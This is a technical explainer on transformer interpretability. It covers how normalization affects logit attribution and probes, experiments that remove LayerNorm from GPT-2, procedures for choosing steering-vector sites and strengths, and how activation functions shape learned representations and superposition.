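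After the last block, the model normalizes the residual stream and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives every vocabulary token a score called a logit. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last feed-forward layer that have large write columns but almost no direct effect on the logits, because they write along directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero. Their output still increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization divides everything by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

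Suppose a model with RMSNorm has a residual stream of three entries, (4, 2, 0), and two possible next tokens. The output matrix multiplies the first normalized entry by 4 to get the first token's logit, does the same with the second entry for the second token, and ignores the third. The root mean square is 2.58, so the logits are 6.2 and 3.1, and the first token has a probability of 96%. If a neuron then adds 8 to the third entry, the root mean square rises to 5.29, the logits fall to 3.0 and 1.5, and the first token's probability drops to 82%.

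Direct logit attribution, a common method, misses this effect. It multiplies each component's output by the output matrix while holding the normalization scale at its recorded value. Here it would assign the neuron zero contribution to both logits, although removing the neuron would raise the probability from 82% to 96%.

To measure how much the method misses, Stolfo and colleagues replaced neurons' activations in GPT-2 Small with their averages, both with the final scale free to change and with it held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the model's loss was about the same either way. But for six confidence neurons, which the paper calls entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

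The same problem arises when someone traces a probe's score on a normalized vector back to its source. A neuron whose write column is perpendicular to the probe's direction can still lower the score by increasing the norm of the residual stream.

### Holding the scale fixed

Interpretability researchers often hold the scale fixed because this makes normalization linear, so they can split a layer's input into a sum of contributions from separate components. If they use the scale recorded for each token, the contributions add up exactly to the real normalized vector. The contributions don't show what would happen if a component were removed, because removing it would also change the scale.

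The error can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the direct logit attribution of every attention head in GPT-2 Small with the change in the correct token's logit after subtracting that head's output from the final residual stream. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. The fixed scale is more accurate for a component that contributes little to the stream's length, which probably explains why it worked for Stolfo and colleagues' random neurons.

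A cruder approximation uses one average scale for all tokens. Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that σ varies little between most tokens in GPT-2 but is much larger on the first token and on end-of-text tokens. But using constant scales in every LayerNorm at once broke the model beyond repair. Its loss stayed above 20 or became NaN, compared with about 3 normally.

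### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Heimersheim got around this by removing the LayerNorms gradually while fine-tuning GPT-2 Small:

1. Average σ over 16 prompts, with a separate average for the first token.
2. Fine-tune the model for about 200 steps with every LayerNorm in place.
3. Replace σ with the constant in one LayerNorm at a time, training briefly after each change. The feed-forward LayerNorms come first, followed by those for attention queries and keys, those for attention values, and the final one.
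4. Remove the special constants for end-of-text tokens and the first token.

After fine-tuning removes LayerNorm, only fixed linear operations remain in its place, and the neighbouring weights can absorb them. The fine-tuning used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one A100 graphics processor. The best model without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the loss was 2.900 without LayerNorm and 2.850 with it. Heimersheim estimates that a gap of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

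Baroni and colleagues extended the method to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). The original procedure failed on larger models, so they added a training penalty that keeps σ similar across tokens. The table compares their models with controls given the same amount of fine-tuning. The filtered Pile leaves out texts containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| GPT-2 model | OpenWebText, with LayerNorm | Without | Filtered Pile, with LayerNorm | Without |
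|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gaps. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01, but its average loss was 130 because it made extremely confident errors on a few texts. A model whose average loss is only slightly higher on ordinary text can therefore still fail severely on unusual inputs, which a safety monitor also has to handle.

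Removing LayerNorm improved some interpretability measurements but not others:

| Measurement | With LayerNorm | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error of direct logit attribution (Small) | 49% | 0% |
| Error of attribution patching (Small) | High | No significant change |
| Largest length of the first token's vector (Medium) | About 3,600 | About 500 |
| Heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention | 55% | 45% |
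| Effect of averaging out the top three confidence neurons (Medium) | Higher loss | None |
| Entropy of the predictions (Medium) | 2.86 | 2.53 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if one activation took its value from another prompt. Many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, but this result suggests that other nonlinear parts of the transformer cause them. The lower entropy means that the model became more confident. Its accuracy did not rise to match, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 0.02 to 0.034.

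*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) helps explain the overconfidence. Once the correct token has the highest logit, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 lowers the training loss. Final normalization rescales the model's last vector, so the model can't multiply its logits just by making that vector longer. Kanavalau and colleagues therefore removed the internal LayerNorms and kept the final one. Their GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.514 on OpenWebText and only 2.530 on the unfiltered Pile, where Baroni and colleagues' model averaged 130. But keeping the final normalization also keeps the nonlinearity that makes direct logit attribution inexact.

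*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalization layers from a GPT-2-sized model with a different attention function, which raised the loss by 0.009 in a single run. Only Kanavalau and colleagues used gated RMSNorm models in these experiments. Their models had up to 30 million parameters and lost 0.7 to 1.5%. None of the experiments tested whether a safety probe became more accurate.

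### Dynamic Tanh

Dynamic Tanh, which Jiachen Zhu and others proposed in 2025, replaces normalization with a function that acts on each entry separately:

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

The model learns α, γ and β. With α = 0.5 and no gains or shifts, entries of 1, 4 and 1,000 become 0.46, 0.96 and 1.00. The entry of 1,000 no longer shrinks the others, but it becomes almost indistinguishable from an entry of 20.

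The function is monotone and keeps every entry's sign, but it is nonlinear. Doubling (1, 4) to (2, 8) changes the output from (0.46, 0.96) to (0.76, 1.00), which points in a different direction. Unlike a fixed scale, the function can't be folded into the neighbouring weights, and applying it to each component's contribution separately and summing the results doesn't give the full output. For that reason, Baroni and colleagues consider it less helpful for interpretability than a linear replacement. It did prevent massive activations in the 7-billion-parameter comparison, which is an advantage for a monitor.

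### A procedure for a probe

1. Choose the side according to the question. The normalized vector is the better choice for finding out what the next layer can use. The raw stream also shows length and is suitable for detecting whatever the model has accumulated so far. If either would do, train a probe on each and compare them on new kinds of text.

2. Save the exact attachment point with the probe. Some software moves the gains γ into the next layer's weights, so its "normalized" vector differs from the one in the original model. Some designs also have extra normalization layers, such as those after each layer in Gemma 2 or inside the feed-forward layers of softmax linear unit models.

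3. Leave out the first token, and any other token with massive activations, unless the monitor must read it.

4. Standardize each coordinate by subtracting its training average and dividing by its training standard deviation. Unlike RMSNorm, this uses the same constants for every token, so it doesn't change what is linearly readable. It does keep large coordinates from dominating a probe whose training penalizes large weights. If 1% of the training tokens had a value of 1,000 at some coordinate, its standard deviation would be about 100 and its ordinary variation would almost disappear, which is another reason for the previous step.

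5. Check whether the probe depends on length. Train one probe on vectors rescaled to length 1 and another on length alone. If length alone predicts the label, find out whether the two classes differ in source, token position or prompt length. Then multiply the raw test vectors by 0.8 and 1.2 and count how many decisions change.

6. Check the outlier coordinates. List those whose largest values are at least 100 times the layer's median absolute value, and calculate how much each adds to the score. Replace them with their training averages and measure accuracy again. A large drop means that the probe relies on a few coordinates that may be different after retraining.

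7. When tracing a score on the normalized side back to individual neurons or heads, remove each one twice, once with the scale fixed and once with it free to change. If the results differ, the component affects the score partly by changing the length of the stream.

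## Choosing where to add a steering vector and how strong to make it

A steering vector affects the model's output only through the layers after the point where an operator adds it. Feed-forward layers can shrink or reverse its effect, and normalization layers limit how much lengthening the vector helps. The best site and strength therefore depend on both the model's design and the behaviour the operator wants.

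### Sites around the feed-forward layer

An operator can add the vector v before a feed-forward layer, to the layer's output, or after the block has added that output to the residual stream. In the table, u is the residual stream after attention, and z is u after normalization.

| Site | Output of the block |
|---|---|
| Before the layer, on the normalized copy | u + FFN(z + v) |
| Before the layer, on the stream | u + v + FFN(Norm(u + v)) |
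| On the layer's output | u + (FFN(z) + v) |
| After the block's addition | (u + FFN(z)) + v |

When a vector is added to the residual stream before the layer, it passes through the layer and also continues along the stream unchanged. Adding a fixed vector to the layer's output has the same effect as adding it to the stream after the block adds that output to the stream, except in models such as Gemma 2.

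### How much passes through a gated layer

A gated neuron with gate value g and linear value ℓ outputs φ(g) × ℓ before multiplying by its write column. Adding a small v to z changes g by gate · v and ℓ by up · v. The product rule then gives the approximate change in the neuron's output:

change ≈ φ′(g) ℓ (gate · v) + φ(g) (up · v)

Here φ′(g) is the slope of the activation function at g. The slope times the linear value scales the vector's effect on the gate path, and φ(g) scales it on the linear path. The change in the layer's output is the sum of each neuron's change times its write column. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives this sum in matrix form. A plain neuron has only one path, and its change is φ′ of the pre-activation times read · v.

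Suppose a neuron has a gate value of −2 and a linear value of 3, and adding v raises both by 0.5. The table compares the result with what happens when the gate value is 2.

| Function in the gate | Slope at −2 | Value at −2 | Change at gate −2 | Change at gate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| SiLU | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.26 | 2.52 |
| GELU | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 2.61 |

When the gate value is −2, ReLU passes on none of a small steering vector, while SiLU passes on about a tenth of what it would at 2, with the opposite sign. The sign flips because SiLU's slope and value are both negative at −2. Between −1.28 and 0, SiLU's slope is positive, so only the linear path reverses. Since most gates are closed at any given token, most neurons pass on little of a small steering vector, and some of what they pass on has the wrong sign.

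The formula holds only for small changes. At six times the strength, the same vector raises the gate value from −2 to 1 and the linear value from 3 to 6. For SiLU, the formula predicts a change of −1.5, but the real change is +5.1 because the gate has opened. For ReLU, it predicts 0, but the real change is +6. The effect measured at low strength can therefore have the opposite sign from the effect at high strength.

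If the operator adds v to the stream instead of to z, RMSNorm acts on v first. For a small v, and ignoring the gains, RMSNorm removes the part of v that points along the stream and divides the rest by the stream's root mean square.

### Why the end of the block is a good default

Adila and colleagues recommend steering after the block's residual addition. They judge each site by how well steering there can reproduce the effects of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change all three matrices of a gated layer. Changes to W_gate and W_up alter the gate and linear values, much as steering before the layer does. A change to W_down adds another term, which steering at the layer's output can reproduce but steering before the layer doesn't.

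The argument for moving from the feed-forward layer's output to the end of the block applies to adapters, not fixed vectors. An adapter is a small trained network that uses the activation at its site to compute the change it adds. At the feed-forward output, that change can depend only on what the layer produced. At the end of the block, it can depend on the whole residual stream, including attention's output. In a Llama model, Adila and colleagues found that the norm of the feed-forward output was only 40 to 70% of the norm of the block's output. If W_down were zero, an adapter on the feed-forward output would add the same vector to every token, while one at the end of the block could still vary its change from token to token.

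An adapter at the end of the block can't always copy one at the feed-forward output. Adila and colleagues prove that a linear adapter can copy it exactly if the feed-forward outputs and the vectors u lie in subspaces that share only the zero vector, but they note that this rarely holds. Otherwise, the error is small if examples that the feed-forward adapter changes in similar ways are also close together in the whole stream.

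They tested adapters at every layer on six benchmarks of common sense, mathematics and long-list processing. Adapters with at most 0.04% of the model's parameter count came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average. They also trained a single fixed vector for each layer, which is closer to ordinary steering. The table shows the average difference from full fine-tuning, including for two other methods with few parameters, LoFiT, which edits selected attention heads, and JoLA, which learns where to intervene.

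| Model | One vector per layer, after the addition | LoFiT | JoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −7.3 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −4.5 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 | −2.3 | −3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −9.2 | −8.9 |

The fixed vectors did much better on the Llama models but not on Gemma or Qwen. Most of the gap on Llama-3.1-8B comes from Winogrande, where LoFiT and JoLA scored about 50%, which is chance on a test with two answer options.

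These results don't isolate the effect of the site. ReFT, an earlier adapter method, also edits the residual stream but scored 2.8 to 10.9 points below full fine-tuning, so the form of the adapter must matter too. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effect of the site from the effect of steering every layer.

A steering vector sometimes needs to pass through a feed-forward layer to work. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, with one vector at one layer in each run. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the second-to-last block's vector after the last block instead lowered accuracy. Adding it inside the last block, between attention and the feed-forward layer, kept more than half of the gain, so much of the benefit came from how the feed-forward layer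 transformed the vector.

### Llama and Gemma before the feed-forward layer

Models differ in how well they respond to a vector added before the feed-forward layer. One comparison used a Llama model with SiLU gates and a Gemma model with GELU gates. The steering vector was a fine-tuned model's activation at one layer minus the base model's activation at that layer. Steering counted as successful if adding this vector to the base model's attention output moved the base model's next-token probabilities closer to the fine-tuned model's.

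On Winogrande questions, the vector worked at many layers in Llama, especially the middle ones. It had the most effect on the tokens that gave the answer's letter and the answer itself. In Gemma, it had almost no effect after layer 0, but steering after the feed-forward layer worked there too, mostly in the middle layers and on the same tokens.

The comparison does not show that the GELU activation function made Gemma harder to steer. GELU's output approaches zero faster than SiLU's as inputs become more negative, but the two scaling terms in the formula, φ′(g)ℓ and φ(g), had similar sizes in both models. The models also differ in their weights, training and normalization, and the extra RMSNorm in recent Gemma models would rescale a vector added to attention's output.

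It is also unclear whether the feed-forward layer alone blocked the vector, because attention adds its output directly to the residual stream too. Testing the effect of the activation function itself would require training two models that differ only in using SiLU or GELU, then steering both in the same way.

### Strength after normalization

RMSNorm gives every layer an input of roughly fixed length, so a stronger steering vector leaves less room for everything else in the stream. Suppose the stream has length 100 at some token, and the steering direction has length 1 and lies at right angles to it. At strength α, the combined vector has length √(100² + α²). With gains of 1, the original direction's share after RMSNorm is

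100 / √(100² + α²)

and the steering direction's share is α divided by the same root. The squares of the two shares add up to 1.

| Strength | Share of original direction | Share of steering direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

Raising the strength from 300 to 1,000 hardly increases the steering direction's share, but it removes two-thirds of the remaining original content. If the steering vector instead points in exactly the same direction as the residual stream, the next layer's input doesn't change.

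The same strength has different effects on different tokens. A strength of 100 turns the stream by 45 degrees at a token where the stream's length is 100, but by less than 2 degrees at a first token where its length is 3,600. Giving the strength as a fraction of the stream's length at the chosen layer is therefore more informative.

### What happens as the strength rises

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) develops a theory for a simplified language model that turns each context into a vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, without normalization. The theory assumes that every context contains only one concept and that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. The steering vector is a difference in means.

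For each token t, let M(t) be its average log-probability in the contexts with the target concept minus its average in those without. Steering at strength α adds αM(t) to the token's logit, apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens. The new probability is therefore proportional to

p(t) × e^(αM(t))

Suppose the concept is joy and a prompt has three possible next tokens: "the", "happy" and "ecstatic", with M equal to 0, 1 and 2.

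| Strength | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

As the steering strength increases, "happy" becomes more likely at first and then less likely, because "ecstatic" gains faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in this way, except that tokens with the highest M keep rising and those with the lowest keep falling. The combined probability of the joyful words follows an S-shaped curve. A moderate strength can therefore favour the concept while leaving the model a choice of words, whereas a high strength makes it repeat a few. The strength at which each token's probability peaks depends on the prompt, so no single strength is best for every input.

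The theory also predicts that, for small strengths α, the loss on ordinary text rises in proportion to α², so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the added loss. Under this theory, even weak steering always adds some loss, but not much.

In a real transformer, each layer normalizes its input, so its output stays bounded as αv grows. At very high strengths, αv therefore dominates the residual stream, and the logits approach those that the output matrix gives for the normalized steering vector alone. The model then makes the same predictions for every prompt, and increasing the strength further changes almost nothing.

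Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models and twelve concepts. They found the predicted bumps in next-token probabilities. Loss on a million tokens of web text rose as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off. Another language model judged whether responses showed the concept, and the share that did mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. The exceptions included cases where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text became incoherent.

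### When one normalization layer blocks a vector

When Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, performance dropped sharply at two neighbouring layers. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Where the vector was added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3% |
| Layer 16 | 40.1% |
| Layer 22 | 35.5% |
| Layer 23 | 20.9% |
| Layer 24 | 21.1% |
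| Layer 25 | 38.2% |
| All layers | 42.9% |

To find the cause, they trained new vectors at each point between the feed-forward layers of blocks 24 and 25. Performance largely recovered when they added the vector after the normalization layer at the start of block 25. A vector there changes only the input to attention in block 25, so it has fewer routes to the output than a vector added to the residual stream, but it worked better.

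The experiment shows that steering can fail at one layer because of the specific point where the vector is added. It does not show whether the division by length or the normalization layer's gains caused the failure. Because it used a new vector at each point, it also does not show that moving an existing vector would work as well.

The vectors that worked at different layers produced different changes in later activations. A vector's effect kept a fairly consistent direction as it passed through the model, but within several layers that direction was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for the later layer. An operator who moves to a new layer should therefore compute a new vector there.

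### Activation plateaus

A model's output can also barely change as steering gets stronger, then change sharply. One test for this uses two prompts that differ only in their last token. It shifts that token's activation in an early layer from its value in the first prompt to its value in the second, in small steps, and measures how far the model's output has moved from the first prompt's output toward the second's. In GPT-2 Large, the output changes steadily for some pairs of prompts. For others, it has activation plateaus, which are stretches where it barely changes. It stays close to the first prompt's output for many steps, switches quickly, and then stays close to the second's.

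The plateaus in GPT-2 Large come mainly from its feed-forward layers. Holding the feed-forward outputs fixed during the steps removes the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed has little effect. The plateaus become flatter and the boundary between them becomes sharper with each layer the activation passes through. Near the boundary, small changes in a feed-forward layer's input have larger effects on its output, and more neurons switch between positive and negative GELU outputs.

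Normalization does not seem to be necessary for the plateaus, which are almost identical in the version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm. But that model was originally trained with LayerNorm, so a model trained without it from the start might behave differently. The experiments also cover only one activation function and paths between two real activations, while a steering vector can push the residual stream toward points that no prompt would produce.

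Plateaus can cause an operator who tests widely spaced strengths to miss a usable one between them. The vector may appear to do nothing at one strength and too much at the next.

### Properties that a probe can detect but a vector can't control

Sometimes steering fails at every site and strength, even though a probe reliably detects the property. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly in at least six out of ten attempts. On some of the other attempts, the model reasoned at length and reached a wrong answer, which Liu calls overthinking. A linear probe distinguished these wrong answers from correct ones with 81.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 71.6% for distinguishing them from other errors, where always guessing the more common kind would be right 66.7% of the time.

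Liu then tried 29 ways of adding fixed vectors to the residual stream, varying the type of vector, the layers and the strength. None reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. Vectors aimed at the specific type of error lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and a vector for the direction shared by all error types lowered it by 12.1 points.

Steering changed 38 to 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, so the vectors were strong enough to have an effect. But steering made at least as many correct answers wrong as it made wrong answers correct. The software also worked, since adding a refusal vector with the same code raised the number of refusals from 4 to 9 out of 50 borderline requests.

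Liu attributes the steering failure to overlap between the overthinking direction and computation that the model needs to answer correctly. Only about 12% of the direction's squared length was specific to overthinking, and the rest lay along the direction shared by all errors. The refusal direction barely overlapped with that shared direction. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made little difference on average. These results fit Liu's explanation, but comparing two directions can't establish how much overlap makes steering fail.

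Liu got better results with a small nonlinear network trained to move activations from overthinking toward the average for correct answers, while changing activations from correct answers as little as possible. Adding the network's output at layer 16 raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct answers wrong.

The improvement may have come more from the network's ability to compute a different change for each activation, which a fixed vector cannot do, than from its nonlinearity. Liu did not test a linear adapter trained in the same way, so the improvement does not show that nonlinearity was necessary. In experiments by Adila and colleagues, nonlinear adapters were only slightly better than linear ones.

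Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. People's willingness to take risks depends on whether an earlier gain or loss is final or still unrealized. A direction at layer 18 separated the two situations in new prompts, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's bets, which could range from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The average bet rose by 15 francs at a strength of +100 and by 12 francs at −50, although steering in opposite directions should have had opposite effects.

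A probe can still be useful when steering fails. Liu used one to decide when the medical model should withhold its answer. Keeping the 60% of answers that the probe rated most reliable raised accuracy by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

### A procedure for choosing site and strength

1. **Measure the stream.** Record its median length at each candidate layer on the tokens to be steered. Leave out the first token and others with massive activations.

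2. **Start after the block's addition.** Try several layers between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the model, and compute a separate vector for each. If one layer does much worse than its neighbours, try the normalized input of the next layer. The feed-forward layer's own input is worth testing too, but success there in one model family is weak evidence for another.

3. **Sweep relative strengths in both directions.** Reasonable first values are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 times the median length, each with a plus and a minus sign. At right angles to the stream, a strength of 0.2 leaves the original direction with a share of 0.98, and a strength of 1 leaves 0.71. Add values in between wherever the behaviour changes suddenly.

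4. **Measure the cost along with the effect.** At each strength, record how often the target behaviour appears, the loss on ordinary text and the score on a test of general ability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output clearly breaks down, and then choosing the most effective strength below it that stays within a set limit on added loss.

5. **Run controls.** Compare the vector with random vectors of the same length. Use the same code to steer something that is known to work, such as refusal. Try a simple change to the prompt as well: Sinii and colleagues got about three-quarters of their last-layer vector's gain in Qwen just by adding the word "To" to the end of the prompt.

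6. **Test the final choice on new prompts.** Include prompts of different types and lengths, because the best strength can change with the input.

The results of the sweep can help to identify what went wrong:

| Sign of failure | Possible cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One layer fails but its neighbours work | A normalization layer weakens the vector | Add a vector after that normalization layer |
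| No effect, then a sudden jump | The stream crosses a plateau boundary | Test smaller steps around the jump |
| Plus and minus change the behaviour in the same way | The effect isn't specific to the direction | Compare with random vectors and compute the vector from new examples |
| Repeated words, stray punctuation or broken answer formats | The vector is too strong | Lower the strength, and count malformed answers separately |
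| Nearly the same output for every prompt | The vector dominates the stream | Lower the strength substantially |
| Many answers change but accuracy doesn't improve | The direction overlaps with something the model needs | Train an adapter, or use the direction only for monitoring |

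## How the activation function changes what a network learns to represent

The activation function limits what a monitor can read from a trained model and how far a steering vector's effect propagates. It also affects what the model learns during training, because its slope affects how much each example changes each weight. Networks trained on the same task with different activation functions can therefore keep different information about their inputs, or arrange the same information differently. Most of the evidence comes from very small networks, which researchers can train many times while changing only the activation function.

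### Tanh networks mirror the labels

*Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) compared ReLU with Tanh, an S-shaped function whose outputs run from −1 to 1. The networks had a single layer of neurons, called the hidden layer, between input and output. In the simplest task, the inputs formed four clusters around random points, and the network had to output 0 for clusters A and B and 1 for clusters C and D. Only the weights into the hidden layer changed during training, but training the output weights as well gave similar results.

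Both kinds of network learned the task, but their hidden layers arranged the clusters differently.

| Measure | What it captures | Higher in |
|---|---|---|
| Target alignment | Inputs are similar in the hidden layer when their labels match | Tanh |
| Input alignment | Inputs are similar in the hidden layer when the raw inputs are similar | ReLU |
| Parallelism score | Changing the label moves the activations in the same direction, whatever else is true of the input | Tanh |
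| Cross-condition generalization | A linear probe trained under one condition works under the others | Tanh |
| Decoding of untrained groupings | A linear probe can separate groups that the task ignores, such as A and C from B and D | ReLU |

A linear probe could decode the trained grouping from both ReLU and Tanh networks. It could also decode the untrained groupings fairly well, but its accuracy on those rose during training in ReLU networks and fell in Tanh networks.

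The difference persisted in larger networks. Tanh networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers matched the labels more closely in their last layer than ReLU networks did. Alleman and colleagues also trained image classifiers, including the standard ResNet-18, on ten kinds of object grouped into five labels. The measures differed in the same direction, though by varying amounts.

### Why ReLU neurons specialize

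The explanation lies in the slope of each function. When a network learns from an example x, the change in a hidden neuron's read row is proportional to

error × slope at (read · x) × x

Suppose a neuron should respond to clusters A and B, and its pre-activation is currently 2 on A and −0.5 on B. ReLU's slope is 1 at 2 and 0 at −0.5, so only inputs from A change the neuron's weights, and its response to A grows. Another neuron that happens to respond to B initially will specialize in B, and together the two neurons preserve the difference between the clusters.

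Tanh's slope is 0.07 at A's input of 2 and 0.79 at B's input of −0.5. If the errors are equal, B changes the weights about eleven times as much as A, so the neuron's response to B catches up with its response to A. Most Tanh neurons end up responding to the label rather than to one cluster within it.

Tanh flattens out at both ends and is nearly a straight line around zero, and either difference from ReLU could matter here. To separate their effects, Alleman and colleagues capped ReLU at 1, which makes it flat at both ends but leaves the corner at zero. Networks with the capped function behaved almost exactly like Tanh networks. Shifting ReLU so that zero fell on its straight part had only a modest effect.

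GELU and SiLU also flatten out at only one end, so the same mechanism should make them preserve more of the input than Tanh does, but the main experiments did not include them.

### What this means for a probe

Safety monitors often look for a property that isn't part of the training target. For example, a model that learns to answer questions correctly doesn't need to represent whether the user is a child. These results suggest that a function with one flat end makes such a property easier to read. When the property is part of the training target, tanh has the advantage, because a probe trained on one kind of input is more likely to work on others.

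The size of the effect depends on how much information about the input a network needs to predict its target. A network trained on a single yes-or-no label can ignore almost everything else about its input. A language model needs to make many distinctions at once to predict the next token, so it can discard fewer of them. The networks in the experiments are less like language models than like reward models, which output one score, or models fine-tuned as classifiers. Fine-tuning a model in this way could therefore weaken probes for properties that don't affect the new labels.

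### Two features in one dimension

The activation function also affects superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature was usually 0 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. With two features and one dimension, the network often learned W = (1, −1), so h = x₁ − x₂ and the two features point in opposite directions. The table compares the network with and without the ReLU when b is 0.

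| Features | Stored value h | Rebuilt without ReLU | Rebuilt with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

ReLU sets the spurious negative value to zero, so the network recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. Recovery fails only when both features occur together, which happens in 0.25% of inputs if each is independently present in 5%.

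A ReLU readout recovers rare features more accurately than a linear readout can. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how well each method recovers features that are either 0 or 1. When each feature is active 5% of the time, the ReLU readout explains 94.7% of its variance, and at 1% it explains 99%. The best linear readout explains exactly half, however rare the features are.

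That limit applies to estimating a feature's value, but a monitor usually only has to detect whether the feature is present. A threshold at h = 0.5 detects the first feature whenever it occurs without the second. When both occur, they cancel and the monitor misses the first, as in the earlier example of a weapons request in French. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to place two features in opposite directions if the features never occurred together in training. Such misses would therefore be rare on ordinary text, but an unusual prompt that combined the two features could cause one. A monitor's test set should therefore include combinations that are rare in ordinary text.

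Networks can also pack features more tightly. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and only two dimensions to store them in, it stored just the two most important features if all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposed pairs, and when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so a feature with a value of 1 adds 0.31 to each neighbour's reading. A constant b of −0.31 returns that reading to 0 but also lowers the feature's own reading.

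These networks apply the ReLU only when reading out the features, so h itself can be negative. Elhage and colleagues also tried applying a ReLU to h. A single neuron then can't represent two features as opposite directions, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature as long as features were present at least half the time. When features were present at most 4% of the time, each one activated a different pair of neurons, so every neuron responded to several features. Neurons with a ReLU can therefore be easy to interpret when features are common but still hard to interpret when features are rare, as most specific concepts in text are.

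### Other functions in the same toy model

Lad and Kostolansky extended the experiment to other functions in a student project, *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* (2023). They replaced only the ReLU at the readout. The middle columns below show why the choice of function might matter. These columns give each function's outputs for features (0.8, 0) stored as h = 0.8, before training adjusts the weights and constants to suit the function. The correct outputs are 0.8 and 0.

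| Function | Present feature | Absent feature | What the student project found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.80 | 0 | Many opposed pairs |
| GELU | 0.63 | −0.17 | Usually at most two features per dimension, one of them dominant |
| SiLU | 0.55 | −0.25 | Almost the same as GELU |
| Sigmoid | 0.69 | 0.31 | All features overlap unless they are always present |
| Tanh | 0.66 | −0.66 | Almost no superposition |

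Tanh passes the spurious negative reading through at full strength, so the network gains little from having features share a dimension. The features in this task were never negative, so half of Tanh's output range was useless, and the result might be different for features that can take either sign.

In a larger experiment, the project also reports nearly 20 features per dimension for sigmoid. This can't be a literal count, because the experiment had only 200 features and 20 dimensions, an average of 10 per dimension at most. The measure probably grows with the size of the weights, as Elhage and colleagues' version does, and sigmoid needs large weights to produce outputs near 0 or 1.

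An informal forum exercise with 26 functions also found little superposition with Tanh. Losses hardly differed between functions, even when the amount of superposition differed greatly. However, the write-up describes GELU as having less superposition than ReLU and also as among the functions with the most. Neither project is strong evidence that GELU or SiLU makes a language model easier to read, since both changed the function used to read the compressed vector, not the one that produces neurons' activations.

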